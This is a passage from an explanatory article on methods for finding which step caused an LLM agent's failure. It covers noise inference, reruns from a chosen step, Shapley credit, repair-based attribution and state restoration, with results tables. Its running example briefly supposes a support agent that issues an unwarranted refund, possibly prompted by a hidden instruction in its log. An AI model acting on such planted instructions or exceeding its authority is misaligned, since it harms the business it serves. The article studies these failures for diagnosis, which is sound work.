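- **Abduction.** The token noise is known because the agent uses a Gumbel-max sampler. The network's noise, such as signal conditions and bursts of traffic, has to be inferred from the configuration and the measurements.
- **Action step.** The operator's new request replaces the old one.
- **Prediction.** The agent writes a new configuration with the old token noise, a simulator runs it with the inferred network noise, and the agent writes a new report, again with the old token noise.

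Farzaneh and colleagues infer the network's noise by running the simulator many times with known noise values and training a neural network to estimate those values from the configuration and the measurements. They then apply the neural network to the recorded episode. Its estimate is a probability distribution, so repeated draws from it can lead to different counterfactual reports.

The "real" network in these experiments was also a simulation, more detailed than the one used for the analysis. Rerunning it with the same seed and the new request gave the true counterfactual. The grid-world experiments described earlier had no such check on individual runs. The table compares the method with two forms of re-simulation that ignore the recorded episode, over 100 test cases.

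| Error compared with the true counterfactual | With inferred noise | Fresh run of the "real" network | Fresh run of the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, mean absolute error | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Delay, mean absolute error | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Share of time with speed above 5 Mbps | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Share of time with delay above 15 ms | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The last two rows are closest to a safety requirement such as "delay must stay below 15 ms". Inferring the noise gave better results than a fresh run of the "real" network, even though the simulator was simplified. When GPT-4 compared the reports with the true one, it chose the report based on inferred noise in 92 per cent of cases and the one from the fresh "real" run in 8 per cent.

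Farzaneh and colleagues also offer a guarantee, using a statistical technique called *conformal* calibration. The method generates several reports, keeps those that are good enough and not too similar to each other, and stops when the best one reaches a set quality. It chooses the thresholds for these steps using episodes whose true counterfactual is known. The operator can require, for example, that the reports it keeps include at least one acceptable report in at least 90 per cent of episodes. With the paper's 150 calibration episodes and a 5 per cent risk of approving a bad setting of the thresholds, a single candidate setting passes only if it fails in at most 8 episodes. If no setting passes, the method gives no answer.

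The guarantee holds on average over episodes similar to those used for calibration, and it doesn't identify which report in the set is acceptable. If one report describes a violation and another doesn't, the operator still can't tell whether the other policy would have avoided the violation. Calibration also requires true counterfactuals, which can only be generated in an environment that can repeat the same noise. For a physical network, the operator would have to calibrate on a simulator, and the guarantee would then apply to the simulator. The experiments covered only one round of configuration and response, while the support agent went through several.

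### Running the agent again from a chosen step

Developers often skip abduction and run the agent again from some point in the record. Shah's software keeps the recorded actions before step k, then lets the agent decide again at step k and continue to the end. It repeats this many times, compares the share of bad outcomes with the recorded result, and reports a confidence interval for the difference. The developer can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier text, or switch to another model from step k onwards.

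Every step after step k uses fresh randomness, which makes the responsible step harder to find. Suppose a run fails only if two decisions both go wrong, as they did in the recorded run, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the agent makes it again.

| Decide again from | Chance of failure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| the first decision | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.91 |
| the second decision | 0.3 | 0.70 |
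| a later, irrelevant step | 1 | 0 |

The first decision seems more important only because repeating it also repeats the second. An irrelevant step before both would also show a reduction of 0.91. Shah therefore looks for the *point of commitment*, the latest step at which deciding again still makes a measurable difference, which here is the second decision. The rule finds the last chance to prevent the failure, which may not be where the mistake was made. If an agent misreads its rules at step 2 and happens to overlook a warning at step 9, the rule points to step 9.

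Shah uses the Shapley value to divide credit for the failure among the steps, as Niu and colleagues did for vehicles. He holds various sets of steps at their recorded actions, lets the agent repeat the others, and averages how much each step adds to the chance of failure. He tested this on an artificial system with a planted cause, in which the outcome was bad only if two particular steps out of three both went wrong. The credits were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. Their sum was 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91. That total matches a probability of 0.3 for each error, in which case each of the two steps should receive 0.455, so the estimates are accurate. In a second artificial system, the point-of-commitment rule found the planted decision. Shah has not validated the method on real agents with known causes, and his demonstrations use simulated tools without side effects.

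*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for ways to repair failed runs. A language model proposes up to three small corrections to each step, and the method reruns the later steps with each correction. If any correction leads to success, the step counts as responsible for the failure. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 per cent.

| Task | Failed runs | Repaired | Share |
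|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 330 | 173 | 52.4% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 488 | 201 | 41.2% |
| Difficult web questions (SealQA Hard) | 146 | 32 | 21.9% |
| Medical browsing (MedBrowseComp) | 335 | 149 | 44.5% |

Only the programming repairs were clearly tested by execution. For the two browsing tasks, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded, and for arithmetic the main text and the appendix describe different methods. After checking 30 repairs by hand for each browsing task, Bonagiri and colleagues lowered the rates to 19.9 and 38.4 per cent. The model that proposed the corrections was also given the right answer. Without it, results fell by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard and 6 on MedBrowseComp. A correction written with access to the answer shows that the run could have been saved at that step, but it doesn't show that another policy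 would have saved it.

Counting a step as responsible after one success in three attempts can also lead to blaming harmless steps. If a rerun has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding whatever the correction, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Rerunning the same step without a correction would show how often reruns succeed by luck.

Shah's method and CausalFlow estimate the effect of a change at a given point without abduction of noise, so they don't show whether the change would have avoided the violation under the same circumstances. Suppose the support agent issued the refund because the server that checks orders was down, which happens in 5 per cent of runs. If a developer goes back to the step before the check and tries stricter instructions, the server will usually be working and the agent will refuse the refund, but it would also have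 refused with the old instructions. To find out whether the stricter instructions would have helped in the recorded run, she has to keep the server down.

### Restoring the state before comparing

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for claims that something in an agent's history made it fail. Researchers should restore the agent and its environment to a point in the middle of the run, change only the part of the history blamed for the failure, and let the agent continue. They should also let it continue from the same point without the change, and measure how faithfully the restored system reproduces the original.

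An analyst can correct an earlier error in the history, insert one, replace the history with harmless text of the same length, or attribute the same words to someone else. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who took false statements from a model's own reasoning and presented them as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model then explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

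Editing the history does not undo what the agent has already done. If the agent deleted a file by mistake and the researcher removes the deletion from the text, the file is still missing, and the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen. Comparing this run with the original measures only the effect of what the agent reads. To measure the full effect of the deletion, the researcher has to restart the run from a point before it happened.

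Restoring the environment is also harder than it looks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script so that any difference had to come from the environment. They then restored each snapshot with the original seed and compared what followed with the original run.

| Comparison | Differences with 5% tool failures | Differences with 20% tool failures |
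|---|---|---|
| Restored copy and original run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored copies with each other | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy and original run, with the random generator's position saved | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots were identical byte for byte, but they did not include the random number generator's position. All copies therefore started from the same wrong position and matched each other, so a researcher who compared only the copies would have missed the error. Comparing final results would not have revealed it either, because the script retried failed calls until they worked and always got the same grade.

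The language model can also cause differences. Shah notes that a hosted model's output can vary even when the sampler always picks the most likely token, because rounding depends on how the provider groups requests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of four comparable pairs of answers matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs are very few, but an investigator can make the same check on her own system. If the answers don't match, she has to run both versions many times and compare how often each ends in a violation. This gives her an average effect, but doesn't establish whether the other policy would have avoided the violation in the recorded run.

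To see how common such experiments are, Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model agents each classify the same 41 papers on agent failures. One agent found 22 papers that changed the history or state during a run and then continued it, and the other found 13. The second agent classified the remaining nine as changing the system or the task and scoring whole runs. One agent found a single paper that restored a working intermediate state, and the other found three. Leaving out a paper that rebuilt its states by repeating the recorded commands reduces these counts to zero and two. The agents read only summaries, and the papers came from the researchers' own reading list, so the survey can't show how rare the practice is in general.

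### Finding the step from the log alone

Many methods identify the *decisive step*, usually the earliest one that introduced the error, from the log of a failed run without running the agent again. Shah reports that the best language-model judges found the right step in only about 14 per cent of cases on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs with labelled errors.

Later methods do better. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) pass each step through a language model and examine the model's internal activity. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the method learns which patterns are typical from other failed runs and gives a high score to steps that don't fit. Late steps often score highest because they follow from an earlier mistake, as one wrong click can lead to a long series of failed attempts to recover. The method therefore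 passes some of a late step's score back to the earlier steps that the model attends to most when processing the late one.

The table shows how often it found the labelled step, compared with the best competing method using the same language model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Failed runs | New method | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated by algorithm | 47.6% | 39.7% |
| Who&When, written by hand | 34.5% | 21.8% |
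| CORRECT-Error | 61.8% | 59.9% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 35.7% | 23.3% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 23.2% | 20.3% |

On the last set, a competitor using the larger model GPT-4o reached 28.3 per cent. Some of the test sets are small. Testing used only half of the 58 hand-written runs, so a single run changes the result on those runs by more than three percentage points.

Even a perfect score would mean only that the method agrees with the labels. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that someone who reads a finished log can't tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. The support agent's log might contain both the hidden instruction and a confusing refund policy, and only a run without one of them can show whether the agent would still have paid.

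But testing every step of a 50-step run, with 30 repetitions each, would take 1,500 reruns. An investigator can read the log first and test only the five most suspicious steps, which would take 150 reruns, though she may miss the step that mattered. She also can't restore a live website or a customer's mood to what it was before a given step.
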